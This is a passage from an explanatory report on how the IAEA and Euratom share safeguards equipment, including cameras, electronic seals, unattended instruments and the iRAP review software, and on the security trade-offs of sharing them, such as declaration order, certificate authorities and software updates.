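Central control of patches creates its own security risk. When a manufacturer publishes a fix for a software flaw, it also alerts potential attackers to the flaw. The instrument stays exposed until the IAEA has tested and installed the fix, which may take months if inspectors seldom visit the site.

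The rule is also one-sided, since Tolk and Zendel describe no equivalent right for the partner to approve software. Euratom has to reach its own conclusions, so it has the same reason to worry about a patch that the IAEA installs alone. Two inspectorates could solve this if both reviewed each update and attended its installation, but this would take more staff time and slow repairs.

Calibration needs similar care, because a scale set slightly wrong will make every later reading wrong, even if the seals are intact and the signatures valid. Tolk and Zendel want the joint-use arrangement to specify how the partners will handle calibration and other routine maintenance. The IAEA's 2019 guide adds that both the IAEA and the state's inspectors should have the chance to attend when technicians commission and calibrate measurement systems.

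The other major limit is access to data. The IAEA's general policy is to avoid sharing data, although almost all joint-use arrangements involve some sharing. The partner may receive some data late and other data not at all. Tolk and Zendel count any data that leaves the tamper-indicating enclosure unencrypted as shared, because someone could read it from the cable.

Some of the most useful information for a cheater is about how the equipment itself is working. A partner with a live data feed learns at once when a device has failed and could exploit the gap, which Tolk and Zendel consider especially problematic for seals. They also warn that a partner who watches the signal between a motion sensor and the camera it switches on could learn how much movement the sensor ignores, so designers have to disguise that signal.

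This makes it harder to divide the maintenance work. A partner that repairs equipment for both sides has to know that it has failed, but the IAEA may want to withhold that information. The partners can reduce the problem by covering the same spot with two devices, so that one still watches the material if the other fails.

### The assumed adversary

The strength of protection needed depends on the adversary. Tolk and Zendel assume a "National Level Threat", a state that knows everything about the system except its passwords and its secret or private keys. The state has plenty of time, experts and computing power, and can probably obtain a copy of the equipment to practise on. It may know of unpublished software flaws, and it can reach everything outside the tamper-indicating enclosures, including the cables.

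Cryptographers have long assumed that an opponent knows how a system works, an idea known as Kerckhoffs's principle. A key can be replaced in minutes, but a design known to manufacturers and technicians is hard to keep secret for the decades that a nuclear plant operates. The assumption largely holds for shared equipment, because the partner needs manuals, spare parts and trained staff.

Tolk and Zendel expect that a state could make an exact counterfeit of a housing it damaged while tampering. An inspector therefore learns little from seeing that a housing looks intact and has to check features that are hard to copy. The IAEA's simple seals, for example, have unique patterns or markings as well as a number.

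If a state placed shielding or a radiation source near a detector, the detector would correctly sign a misleading reading, just as a camera would sign a picture of a photograph placed in front of it. To catch this, the IAEA needs evidence from outside the detector, such as a camera aimed at it or a second measurement based on a different physical principle.

### Does the assumption apply to Euratom?

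Tolk and Zendel write that without a directive from the IAEA's Director General, "the partner must be viewed as a potential adversary". Read literally, this applies to Euratom, because they include regional authorities among the IAEA's possible partners and mention no such directive for Euratom. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA also counts regional authorities, states and operators as an "external party". Finch and colleagues name Euratom among the bodies that need a joint-use arrangement to share equipment with the IAEA.

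Other parts of Tolk and Zendel's account fit Euratom less well. Tolk and Zendel describe the adversary as national, and the partners they warn about, who know an instrument's performance or see its data, are operators and state authorities. The 1973 agreement also requires the IAEA to take due account of the effectiveness of Euratom's system, which would make little sense if the IAEA regarded Euratom as hostile.

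The best way to reconcile these points is to treat the adversary as a description of what the equipment must withstand, which the IAEA can use without suspecting Euratom of anything. A government that wanted to divert material might pressure a Euratom employee or steal the employee's credentials, and the Commission might never know. A device that Euratom's own staff cannot alter unnoticed is also protected against someone using their access. Tolk and Zendel do not make this argument, but it explains why a trustworthy partner might still face the full set of conditions.

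The 1992 arrangement for reactors fits this reading, because a Euratom inspector working alone handled only sealed camera units. The two bodies have also worked on security together, though they could still keep certain keys from each other while doing so. At the IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards* in 2014, Johan Stronkhorst presented a security plan for their joint remote monitoring network.

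The IAEA has a similar relationship with ABACC, the agency through which Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants. Marzo (2025) writes that ABACC has carried out more than 3,500 inspections, most of them with the IAEA. The two agencies share equipment but draw independent conclusions. If the IAEA relaxed its conditions for Euratom because it trusted the organisation, ABACC could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

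### "Why don't you trust us?"

Tolk and Zendel report that partners are often frustrated by the limits on access and data, and ask, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel answer that the trust these partners want would often let the partners alter the equipment or the data. Even if a partner never did so, the IAEA could no longer show others that its conclusion was independent. They add that this level of trust would require a directive from the Director General, so inspectors and technicians cannot grant it themselves.

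People also ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's equipment or data. Tolk and Zendel write that, without adequate protections, the only valid answer is "I don't know". This is a good argument against relying on a partner's clean record, because ten years without a detected incident are evidence of honesty only if the equipment would have revealed one.

The argument shows why the IAEA needs protections, but not how many it needs. A state with enough time and experts might defeat almost any device, so someone has to decide when a device is secure enough, and Tolk and Zendel give no threshold. A partner can fairly ask which attack a restriction prevents and whether a cheaper measure would work as well. The IAEA and its partner can discuss these questions because they have the option of agreeing on substitute measures case by case.

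### Why the operator must declare first

An operator declares how much nuclear material each container holds, and inspectors compare the declaration with a measurement. Every measurement has some error, so the two rarely agree exactly and inspectors have to accept small differences. An operator who sees the measurement before declaring can take advantage of this tolerance. Tolk and Zendel therefore say that the IAEA should not share measurement data until the operator has declared.

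An illustrative example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a plant fills 1,000 containers with plutonium and weighs each one once on a shared scale. The example makes three assumptions:

- The scale's errors are random and independent, and follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 g.
- The operator knows the true contents of each container from its own, far more precise measurements.
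- The operator can remove a few grams after the weighing.

Suppose a container holds 1,000 g, but the scale shows 996 g. If the operator sees the reading before declaring the weight, it can declare 996 g and remove 4 g. The declaration then matches both the reading and the remaining contents. If the scale shows 1,003 g instead, the operator declares the true 1,000 g and removes nothing.

About half of the readings will be too low, by 4 g on average. The operator therefore gains an average of about 2 g per container (5/√(2π) = 1.99 g), or 2 kg in total. After about 4,000 containers, the operator would have gained 8 kg, which is the "significant quantity" for plutonium. The IAEA (2015) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded.

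Now suppose the operator has to declare before it sees any readings. It declares 1,000 g for every container but removes 2 g from each before the weighing. No single reading looks suspicious, because 2 g is well within the scale's normal error. But over 1,000 containers, the random errors largely cancel out. The standard error of the average is 5/√1,000 = 0.158 g, so a 2 g shift is about 12.6 standard errors, far more than chance could plausibly produce.

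The IAEA calls a slight falsification of this type a "bias defect". In its 2025 guide on radioactive waste, it gives the example of someone repeatedly removing a very small amount of material from a flow.

An operator who sees the readings could still be caught. The table compares the blind removal with two ways of using the readings. In the second, the operator also copies the readings that are too high, so every declaration matches the scale.

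| Check | Removes 2 g from every container blind | Declares low readings, otherwise the true weight | Declares every reading as shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the average reading with the average declaration | Reading 2 g too low | Reading 2 g too high | No difference |
| Reweigh 100 random containers | About 2 g short on average | No shortage | About 2 g short on average |
| Compare the plutonium entering the process with the declared output | No clear gap | 2 kg missing | No clear gap |

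The strategy in the middle column is the hardest to catch, because each container holds what the operator declared. The average reading is too high by the same 12.6 standard errors, but this looks like a surplus, so inspectors who test only for missing material would overlook it. The IAEA's glossary allows both one-sided and two-sided tests. Inspectors might still notice that half of the declarations match the scale suspiciously well.

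The 2 kg gap in the plant's accounts may be too small to help much. In its 2019 guide, the IAEA gives 1 to 2 per cent as an example of the measurement uncertainty when a plant handles material in loose form. If the containers hold 1,000 kg in total, 1 per cent is 10 kg, which would easily hide a 2 kg loss.

Cameras and seals are a better safeguard here. The operator would have to open about 500 containers after weighing and take roughly 4 g from each. If inspectors seal every container as soon as it leaves the scale, and a camera covers the short distance between the scale and the sealing point, the operator has little opportunity to do this.

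Delaying the data does not protect against a constant error. Suppose the scale always reads 2 g low on top of its random errors. Once the operator has received enough old readings, it can average them to find the bias. It can then declare 2 g too little for every future container and remove that amount after the weighing, and the declarations would still match the readings on average. To prevent this, the IAEA has to check the scale regularly against known weights and correct it before the operator can exploit the error.

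### Committing to a declaration

An inspector who is present can easily enforce the order of events, but this is harder when an instrument works unattended for months. The IAEA's 2018 guide for spent-fuel facilities describes an "inventory mailbox" for this purpose. The operator frequently submits time-stamped declarations to a container or an email address under IAEA control and cannot withdraw them. Inspectors can later compare the declarations with the instrument's data, knowing the operator committed to its figures in advance.

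An operator may also need a quick answer before taking an irreversible step, such as welding a container shut. The IAEA's glossary describes a system that automatically compares the operator's declarations with data from safeguards equipment. It can notify the operator that the required data exist, that they match the declaration and that the next step may go ahead. The operator does not have to see the measurements to get this permission.

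The rule cannot apply to some shared instruments because the operator needs their readings to make its declaration. The 2019 guide gives the example of a plant that processes plutonium for mixed-oxide fuel, where the operator, the state's regulator and the IAEA all use the same system of 142 neutron detectors to estimate how much plutonium is in each vessel and glove box. The operator uses the results, together with its accounts and other methods, to declare its stock at interim checks. Inspectors use the same system to verify the declaration.

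The partners have added authentication so that the IAEA can draw independent conclusions from the system's data. Authentication can show that the counts came from the detectors unaltered, but it can't show that the system converts them into the right mass of plutonium. If the system underestimates the contents of a vessel by 3 per cent, the declaration and the inspector's figure may both be 3 per cent too low. The IAEA has to look for such errors with other evidence, such as the plant's accounts and the annual stock check, which takes place after the operator has cleared the material out of the process.

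## Cameras and seals that both inspectorates can check

Engineers designed the IAEA's current surveillance camera to be shared. The camera is part of the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS), which consists of one or more cameras, a cabinet of storage and network equipment, and software for reviewing the pictures. The NGSS replaces systems that used the older DCM-14 camera module.

Germany and the United States developed the NGSS through their support programmes, which governments use to give the IAEA money, equipment or experts beyond its regular budget. *The ESARDA Working Group on Containment and Surveillance* (Gonçalves, Funk and Richter) lists the design goals. The camera and its security-critical parts had to fit into one tamper-indicating, electronically sealed housing. The system also had to use ordinary network technology, work alongside older equipment and be easy to adopt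 as joint-use equipment. *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* (Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi, 2016) dates the technology to about 2007 and its first field use to 2010.

Hadfi's *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014) adds that unnamed "other Inspectorates" and commercial suppliers took part. Euratom is the most likely inspectorate, because the European Commission's energy department, which runs Euratom's inspections, belonged to a working group that followed the camera's development. The group was part of ESARDA, the European safeguards research association. German and French nuclear companies were also members, and the IAEA attended as an observer.

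Companies under inspection therefore had a chance to learn about the camera that would monitor them, and Germany, a state under inspection, helped to develop it. Their knowledge of the design is a limited concern because the IAEA already assumes that a hostile state knows everything about a device except its passwords and keys. A developer could still build in a hidden weakness, which is one reason for the IAEA to assess each device itself. The IAEA began vulnerability assessments of the NGSS while the prototypes were still being tested.

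### A slow replacement

In October 2014, Hadfi expected the NGSS to replace more than 1,200 cameras worldwide within four to five years, or by late 2019. In July 2024, the IAEA reported that it had "almost completed" the move to cameras based on the DCM-C5 (the NGSS camera) and the DCM-A1. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) repeated that sentence a year later, when the last replacements were more than five years late.

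The IAEA gives no percentage, so it's hard to tell how much work remains. In an article on its surveillance technology, the IAEA says it has more than 1,400 cameras in total. If "almost completed" meant 95 per cent of 1,400, about 70 old cameras would still be in use.

Neither annual report explains the delay. Hadfi mentions one difficulty, the outdated infrastructure in many plants. The engineers reused it to save money, but they had to solve many technical problems first.

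The delay matters because the NGSS is ageing. In 2016, Finker and colleagues expected the technology to become obsolete and the IAEA to need new cameras from 2025 onwards, but in 2025 the IAEA was still installing the last of the NGSS cameras. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) includes new capabilities for future cameras among 17 top priorities that need outside support. The regular budget pays for inspections, but developing new equipment depends heavily on voluntary contributions, so donors partly determine when a successor will be ready.

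The IAEA does not break down its figures by region or partner, so it is unclear how many of the cameras serve both inspectorates in the EU. Still, sharing seems routine. The IAEA notes in both annual reports that state and regional authorities supplied cameras and other hardware for installing and maintaining joint-use equipment.

### One picture from lens to verdict

A training presentation, Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012), describes the camera's security in some detail. The sensor has five million pixels and can take up to one picture a second. A picture of a spent-fuel pond would pass through these steps:

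1. The camera computes a digital signature for the picture with its private key, inside the protected housing.
2. It encrypts the signed picture and saves it on a memory card, also inside the housing.
3. An interface unit in the cabinet, one for each camera, fetches the encrypted picture and saves it on a card of its own.
4. The interface unit passes the picture to a storage unit, which keeps it on two mirrored disks.
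5. An inspector reviews the pictures on site, or the system sends them to the inspectorate over a secure connection.
6. The review software decrypts the picture and checks its signature, and a reviewer looks at what it shows.

By the fourth step there are four signed and encrypted copies of the picture, one in the camera and three in the cabinet. Someone who breaks into the cabinet therefore cannot read the copies, and any change to them would be noticed. The cabinet also has a tamper-indicating enclosure, but a break-in there does less damage than one at the camera, which holds the signing key.

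The camera signs each picture before encrypting it, so only someone who can decrypt the picture can check the signature. A computer that only stores the encrypted files cannot detect a forged picture. But signing first makes sharing easier, because Euratom can decrypt a picture and pass the picture and its signature to the IAEA. The IAEA can then check the picture without trusting Euratom's copy or needing Euratom's decryption key.

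Sandia lists preventing unauthorised deletion among the purposes of authentication, but signing each picture separately is not enough to do this. If someone erases picture 57, the signatures on pictures 56 and 58 are still valid. Reviewers can notice the gap if every signed picture includes a running number, or a time stamp that should follow a regular pattern.

The two inspectorates also have to agree on how often the camera takes pictures. Each disk in a storage unit holds 128 gigabytes, and one unit can serve four cameras. If each picture takes up half a megabyte, a disk holds 256,000 of them. Four cameras that each take a picture every five minutes would fill it in about 222 days, which is long enough for quarterly visits. At one picture a second each, they would fill it in less than 18 hours. An inspectorate that wants to catch a fast movement might ask for a rate that the other finds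 impractical to store and review.

Both inspectorates can use the same review software and still reach separate conclusions, provided each decrypts and checks the pictures itself. Staff of both have tested a newer program, described in *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, that reads pictures from both the old and new cameras. Inspectors can use cryptography to establish whether they are looking at the same authentic picture, but they may still disagree about whether a grey shape at the edge of the pond is a fuel container or maintenance equipment.

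### Who can read a picture and who could forge one

A valid signature shows that a picture came from the holder of a particular key. A reviewer also has to know that this key belongs to the camera above the right pond. The reviewer can check this with a *certificate*, a short file that links a public key to a particular device and is signed by a *certificate authority*. Anyone who trusts the authority can then trust that the key belongs to that device.

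In the NGSS, the inspectorate acts as the certificate authority. Hadfi writes that joint use of the cameras relies on the IAEA's existing public-key infrastructure, its system for issuing and managing keys and certificates.

| Secret | Who holds it | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | The camera | Sign pictures |
| Decryption key | A reader, such as an inspectorate | Read pictures encrypted for that reader |
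| Certificate authority's key | An inspectorate, probably the IAEA for shared cameras | Confirm that a public key belongs to a camera |
| Administrator's credentials | Sandia names no organisation | Change the camera's settings |

An inspectorate that only reads the pictures can check them but not forge them. The certificate authority may be able to forge them. If the IAEA, as certificate authority, wanted to deceive Euratom, it could not obtain the real camera's signing key, but it could create a new key pair and issue a certificate stating that the pair belonged to camera 12. It could then sign invented pictures, and software that checked only the certificate would accept them.

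Euratom could easily guard against this by recording the camera's public key during installation and raising an alarm if any other key appears. Or each inspectorate could issue its own certificate for the same camera key. According to Hadfi's summary, the joint-use procedures allow several inspectorates and states to "securely and independently share and review data", but the summary does not cover how they deal with a dishonest certificate authority. The IAEA has little reason to forge pictures of European fuel ponds, but this weakness would matter much more if the inspectorates were rivals.

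It is also unclear how the partners divide access to the pictures. A camera can produce up to four *virtual channels*, which are separate streams of pictures from the same sensor, and it can hold up to four certificates for encrypting them. Sandia does not explain which partner gets which channel. There are at least three ways to serve two inspectorates:

- **One channel each.** The camera encrypts one stream for the IAEA and another for Euratom. This keeps their keys separate but takes more storage. A storage unit that serves four ordinary cameras can serve only one camera using all four channels, so two channels per camera would probably double the number of storage units.
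- **One channel and a shared decryption key.** This is cheaper, but if the key leaks, neither inspectorate can tell who lost it. The partners also can't exclude one reader without replacing the key for both.
- **One channel with its key encrypted twice.** Each inspectorate gets its own encrypted copy of the picture's key. This saves storage and keeps the readers separate, if the camera's software supports it.

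These choices decide only who can see what, and how easily the partners can change that later.

The camera also has three levels of access. A *device* receives only encrypted information, a *user* can read all the camera's data, and *root* can also give the camera commands. Root access requires both a certificate and a password.

Sandia does not assign these levels to organisations, but the choice matters. Someone with root access could change the interval between pictures from five minutes to five hours. Every picture would still be genuine and have a valid signature, but the camera would miss most of what happened at the pond. If only one inspectorate has root access, the other needs at least a reliable record of every change to the settings.

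### Opening, repairing and updating a camera

Under the IAEA's general conditions for joint use, a partner may open shared equipment only when the IAEA is present. The NGSS camera partly enforces this rule, because opening the housing destroys its cryptographic keys. The IAEA describes a protected core that contains the critical electronics, the image sensor and the secrets. Sandia adds that a master key encrypts all the private keys stored in the camera. Erasing the master key therefore makes the others useless.

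Even if an intruder then repaired the housing perfectly, the camera still could not sign pictures. This is an advantage over a seal or a painted surface, where an inspector has to notice the damage. Pictures taken before the break-in should remain readable, because the inspectorates keep the decryption keys outside the camera.

The same protection makes repairs harder. Technicians cannot open the core to replace a part on site, because the camera would lose its identity. They would have to replace the whole camera and issue a certificate for the new one. If a regional authority supplied the replacement, the IAEA would first have to check that nobody had altered it or copied its keys. Hadfi and Sandia describe no procedure for this.

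Many failures do not require anyone to touch the core:

| What fails | What keeps the record going |
|---|---|
| Mains power | Batteries in the camera and the cabinet |
| The cable to the cabinet | The memory card in the camera |
| One storage disk | The mirrored second disk, until someone replaces the first |
| The camera itself | Nothing in the camera; only a second camera or another instrument can help |

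Replacing a disk is a good job to share, because a Euratom technician could do it alone without gaining any ability to forge pictures or read those encrypted for the IAEA. At worst, the technician could lose the disk, and the memory cards might still hold copies. The IAEA's general conditions would keep the cabinet closed until an IAEA inspector arrived, so the arrangement for the plant would have to allow a technician to open it alone.

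The camera also sends regular messages about its condition, so the inspectorates can learn of a fault before the next visit. On a shared system, these messages need the same care as the pictures.

In its 2025 report, the IAEA gives an availability of more than 99.9 per cent for its digital cameras, radiation instruments, other unattended systems and electronic seals. It bases this figure on the number of failures divided by the number of uses, so fewer than one use in 1,000 ended in failure.

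This measure does not show how long a failed device was out of action, and a week without pictures matters more than an hour. The IAEA attributes the result partly to redundancy, so individual parts may fail more often than whole systems do. The IAEA also reports a single figure for all its equipment, which does not show whether shared cameras take longer to repair because two inspectorates have to agree on who opens them.

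Software updates are riskier than repairs because new software runs inside the housing and may be able to use the signing key. A malicious update could make the camera sign fake pictures, which would then pass every signature check. The IAEA's control over updates does not protect Euratom, but a camera could accept only updates signed by both inspectorates. Sandia's presentation does not describe such a feature or explain how the camera is updated.

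### Electronic seals and the trust in a reading

Electronic seals raise the same questions on a smaller scale. A typical seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre that an inspector has threaded through a closure, such as the lid of a fuel container. If someone opens or cuts the loop, the light stops and the seal records the time.

This idea is more than 40 years old. *VACOSS 3, A versatile and Tamper-Resistant Electronic Sealing System* (Bueker and Arning, 1981) presents an early version from Germany that inspectors could reuse without limit and potentially check remotely. Germany's support programme later developed the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) for the IAEA, with Euratom's participation (Richter, Rosenstock and colleagues, 2004). New safeguards equipment must pass tests for heat, humidity, vibration, shocks, drops and electromagnetic interference.

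When someone opens an EOSS seal, it can trigger an NGSS camera to take a picture. A single cable can connect several seals in a chain. The seal supplies the exact time of the opening, and the camera may show who opened it and what they took out. To leave no trace, an intruder would have to defeat two instruments that detect different things.

It is less clear how the two inspectorates divide the work on a shared seal. Smartt, Brotz and colleagues address the recommendations in *Lifecycle Study of the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS)* to both the IAEA and Euratom, which suggests that both depend on the system. In their summary, they do not specify which inspectorate attaches or reads the seals.

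The cryptographic part of the problem has a standard solution. Suppose an IAEA inspector reads a seal and tells Euratom that the loop has stayed closed since March. Euratom needs to know that the record comes from the right seal, is complete and is recent. Before the visit, Euratom can give the inspector a random number. The seal signs this number together with its record, and Euratom checks the signature afterwards. An old recording of the seal's response would contain the wrong number, so the inspector only has to relay the number and the signed record.

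Two inspectorates can both rely on a seal's readings only if the seal signs them with a private key that neither inspectorate has. Some early monitoring devices instead shared a single secret key with the inspectorate that read them. A second inspectorate would have needed that key to check a reading, and the key would also have let it forge one.

The IAEA has been moving towards key pairs for its instruments in general. *The IAEA's Universal Instrument Token* (2014) sets out the principles that instruments should sign their data with standard public and private keys and that certified tamper-protected devices should hold the private keys. A new seal, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, has begun to replace the EOSS, and by mid-2025 the IAEA had installed it at eight facilities in four states. "Asymmetric" is the usual term for cryptography with key pairs, so the new seal should be easier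 to share.

Reading a seal cannot show whether the inspector threaded the loop correctly. If the lid can open without disturbing the fibre, readings will show a closed loop for years, even if someone opens the lid. Attaching a seal is therefore a more sensitive step than any later reading. An inspectorate that was absent when the seal was attached could ask for pictures of the installation, or send its own inspector to look at the loop on the next visit.

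### Choosing a seal for a spent-fuel cask

Electronic seals are not always the best choice. The ESARDA working group tried out a method for comparing seals by rating three kinds for use on the protective lid of a German spent-fuel cask, a heavy container that may stand in a storage hall for decades. The type E seal is a simple metal cap on a wire, and the VACOSS seal is electronic. The COBRA seal is a loop of many optical fibres. Closing it cuts some strands at random, which leaves a pattern of light that inspectors photograph and compare later.

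Gonçalves and colleagues report these ratings, where 1 is good, 0.5 is satisfactory and −1 is a failure:

| Requirement | Type E | COBRA | VACOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin enough wire | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inspectors can check it in place | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Works from 0 to 80°C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Withstands strong radiation | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Allows remote reading | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Records the time | −1 | −1 | 1 |
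| Reports its own condition | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **−1** | **−1.5** | **4.5** |

The electronic seal scores much higher than the others, but only because the last three requirements all describe things that electronics make possible. Without those three requirements, the metal seal scores 2 and each of the others scores 1.5. Gonçalves and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no good way to weigh unlike factors, such as cost and radiation dose. Their requirements also leave out joint use, although a seal that two bodies can check separately might be worth more than one that tolerates heat slightly better.

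Being able to check a seal in place matters for joint use because both inspectorates can then examine it on the same day. Inspectors have traditionally removed metal seals and sent them to IAEA headquarters for examination, so another inspectorate has to attend that examination or rely on its result. The IAEA is gradually replacing its old metal seal with one that inspectors can check in place.

Seals are also hard to reach in German stores. Aymanns, Rezniczek and colleagues point out that the casks are about six metres high and the seals sit on top. Replacing a seal there takes longer than checking it in place or remotely, and exposes inspectors and storage staff to more radiation. If the IAEA and Euratom each fitted their own seal that needed replacing, they would roughly double the work and the dose. A shared seal avoids this, but an electronic one may not last as long as the storage does,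 probably in part because of radiation, judging by the trial rating.

Smartt and colleagues therefore examined how the EOSS would perform throughout Germany's nuclear phase-out, from reactor operation and shutdown to the removal of spent fuel and decommissioning. They looked for possible upgrades and advised both inspectorates on how to keep the seal reliable and usable for another decade. Even after its successor arrives, someone will have to maintain the old seals until inspectors have replaced them.

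Instead of sealing every cask, inspectorates can use the IAEA's laser curtain, which scans the boundary of a storage area and detects anything that crosses it. By the end of 2024, it was in use at five facilities in four states, and the IAEA had completed field tests at a German spent-fuel store. The European Commission is helping to develop the next version. One laser curtain can replace the seals on many casks, but the inspectorates then depend heavily on a single instrument. If it fails, they may lose track of a whole hall instead of one container, and would need cameras or some remaining seals to avoid remeasuring everything in it.

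## Unattended instruments, remote data and common review software

Cameras and seals are most useful where nuclear material stays in one place. In a plant that processes plutonium or enriches uranium, containers move every day, and inspectors need to know both where each container goes and how much material it holds. The IAEA and Euratom therefore rely on unattended instruments, such as scales and radiation detectors that run day and night with no inspector present.

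These instruments produce far more data than anyone could read, so the two bodies also share software that picks out what inspectors should look at. Sharing this software is a bigger step than sharing a detector, because it affects how both bodies interpret the evidence that detectors supply.

### Measuring plutonium on its way into a store

One such station is at a plutonium store at Sellafield, a reprocessing site in north-west England. The European Commission had it built while the United Kingdom still belonged to Euratom. The earlier way of checking the store put a heavy burden on inspectors and limited the operator's access, according to *Design and use of an unattended measurement and surveillance station*.

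The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), designed and made a single instrument to do all the checks (Richir, Dechamp and colleagues, 2015). Every container of plutonium oxide from the production line had to pass through it before entering the store. The instrument identified and weighed each container, then measured its gamma rays and neutrons.

It needed all these measurements because a scale cannot distinguish plutonium oxide from other heavy powders. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons at almost the same moment. A detector can count these bursts to estimate how much plutonium-240 is present. The gamma rays show what share of the plutonium is plutonium-240.

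Suppose the neutron count indicates 1 kg of plutonium-240, and the gamma-ray spectrum shows that this isotope makes up 25 per cent of the plutonium. The container then holds about 4 kg of plutonium. Plutonium makes up 88 per cent of the oxide's weight, so the powder should weigh about 4.5 kg. If someone had replaced a quarter of the powder with an inert one, the scale might still show 4.5 kg, but the neutron count would indicate only about 3 kg of plutonium.

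Other equipment monitored the store's entrance and, according to Richir and Homer, could distinguish between things such as forklift trucks, people and the trolley that brought in the containers. A radio-tag reader recognised equipment that was allowed to enter. Inspectors could then concentrate on anything unexpected, such as a container that left the measuring station but never reached the store.

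The Commission's energy department assigned the installation to the JRC, and the operator, Sellafield Ltd, supported the work. The Commission therefore probably owned the station and paid most of the cost. The IAEA's role is harder to establish, because it had chosen only some of the United Kingdom's civil plants for inspection.

### Three parties at a French enrichment plant

The roles are clearer at Georges Besse II, a French plant that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. The plant feeds in uranium from drums and collects the enriched product and the depleted remainder, called tails, in other drums. *The European Commission Cooperative Support Programme* (Gonçalves, Abousahl and colleagues, 2014) describes the monitoring system, which relies mainly on instruments that the operator needs anyway.

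| Equipment | Who provided it | What inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|
| Scales and load cells | The operator | How much each drum weighs as it fills or empties |
| Mass spectrometers | The operator | What share of the uranium is uranium-235 |
| Data storage system | Euratom commissioned it | The full history of the weighing data |
| Review tools | The JRC, in agreement with Euratom, the IAEA and the operator | Which drums moved, when and by what route |

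Gonçalves and colleagues give no costs, but the division of work suggests that the Commission paid for the storage system and the tools, and that the IAEA could use them at little expense.

The tools help both inspectorates with the plant's stock check. Inspectors don't need the operator to switch drums, because they can see how each connected drum has been filling or emptying over a 48-hour period. The tools also flag any drum weighed more than once on the accountancy scales, because an operator might present the same drum twice to cover for a missing one.

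The system calculates whether the uranium-235 going in matches what comes out. For example, 1,000 kg of natural uranium contains about 7.1 kg of uranium-235. If the plant turns it into 100 kg of product at 4.4 per cent and 900 kg of tails at 0.3 per cent, the product contains 4.4 kg of uranium-235 and the tails contain 2.7 kg, which add up to 7.1 kg. In 2014 the JRC was working on tools that would add up small daily differences, so that a slow loss would show as a steady drift.

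All of these calculations start from the operator's instruments, so a falsified scale would mislead both inspectorates. The JRC developed a partial remedy for enrichment plants, a laser system that recognises each drum by the fine texture of its surface. An inspector scans a batch of drums with a portable unit, and a fixed unit in a corridor then identifies them as they pass. The system can detect a substituted drum but cannot measure its contents. The IAEA approved it in 2012.

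### From raw readings to a list of events

A detector that takes one reading a second produces 86,400 readings a day, and most of them show only background radiation. In an early call for tenders, described in CORDIS's *Euratom monitoring and logging systems*, Euratom asked for software that would detect events in a plant, such as a tank filling with liquid. The software had to keep at least three months of raw data and two years of events online, and archive everything.

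The archive is important because the list of events depends on how the software defines an event. If the software ignores every rise below 200 counts, and a shielded container causes a rise of only 150, the container will not be on the list. Inspectors can discover the mistake later only if they still have the raw readings.

Euratom and the IAEA now use software that grew out of Euratom's own systems:

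| Program | What it does | Who develops it |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR (Remote Acquisition of Data and Review) | Collects and stores data from instruments in a plant | Euratom, with contractors |
| CRISP | Served as RADAR's review module and combined data from several sensors | Euratom, until it became iRAP |
| iRAP (Integrated Review and Analysis Package) | Finds events and compares them with the operator's declarations | Euratom and the IAEA |

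Swinhoe, Schwalbach and colleagues explain that Euratom's staff assembled a RADAR system for each plant from commercial hardware and their own modules. Standard parts made maintenance easier. Because the staff wrote the software themselves, they could adapt it quickly when inspectors needed something new or an operator changed the plant. RADAR also had to work with a trial device for copying an operator's measurements.

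Most review tools at the time handled only one type of sensor, but CRISP combined several, according to *Towards the Integrated Review of Safeguards Surveillance Data*. Combining sensors lets inspectors follow an object through a plant. Suppose a doorway has a neutron detector on each side. If the reading outside rises ten seconds before the reading inside, something radioactive has probably entered. A camera picture from the same moment can show what it was.

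In 2013 Euratom and the IAEA agreed to develop the program together under its new name, iRAP. It compares the measurements with the movements the operator has declared, according to *Joint Partnership* (Smejkal, Nordquist and colleagues, 2014). If the operator declares 120 movements and the software finds 121, inspectors can go straight to the one without a match.

The IAEA has since expanded its use of iRAP well beyond a pilot. It reports authorising the software for more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025. It is also developing an automated version for two facilities in Japan, where Euratom has no role. A programming mistake made in Luxembourg could therefore affect inspections in Japan.

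### Trusting a program the other body helped to write

The IAEA joined the project partly to save money, since it could adapt existing code instead of starting again. The two bodies share the development costs and the intellectual property under a licence agreement. They also set up a Change Control Board, with members from both, to agree on requirements and review new versions.

They also divided the testing. For the first joint release, selected IAEA inspectors were to check that the program met the IAEA's requirements. Euratom was responsible for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work.

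This division is better at catching mistakes than sabotage. Regression tests compare a new version with the old one, so they are likely to miss an error that both contain. Inspectors can test only the cases they think of. A programmer who wanted to hide one container on one date could write code that passed every test.

Still, review software is less dangerous than the software inside an instrument. A corrupted camera can sign a false picture, and there may be no true picture. Review software works on data that the instruments have already recorded, so if the IAEA came to distrust iRAP, it could analyse the original signed readings with another program. This protection works only if each inspectorate keeps its own copy of the raw data and somebody becomes suspicious.

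Each body could also compile its own copy of iRAP from source code its staff had reviewed, rather than trust that nobody had added hidden code to a ready-made program. The shared licence should make this easier, though reviewing a large program line by line takes a lot of skilled work.

The IAEA also writes some of the shared software. The JRC developed COMPUCEA, an instrument that measures uranium samples on site during joint inspections at fuel plants, and in 2014 the IAEA was writing new software for it. Gonçalves and colleagues report that the JRC and the Commission's energy department would validate the software, and that both the IAEA and the JRC would then adopt it. This division of work is sensible because the people who check the program did not write it and have to rely on it themselves.

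### What leaves the plant

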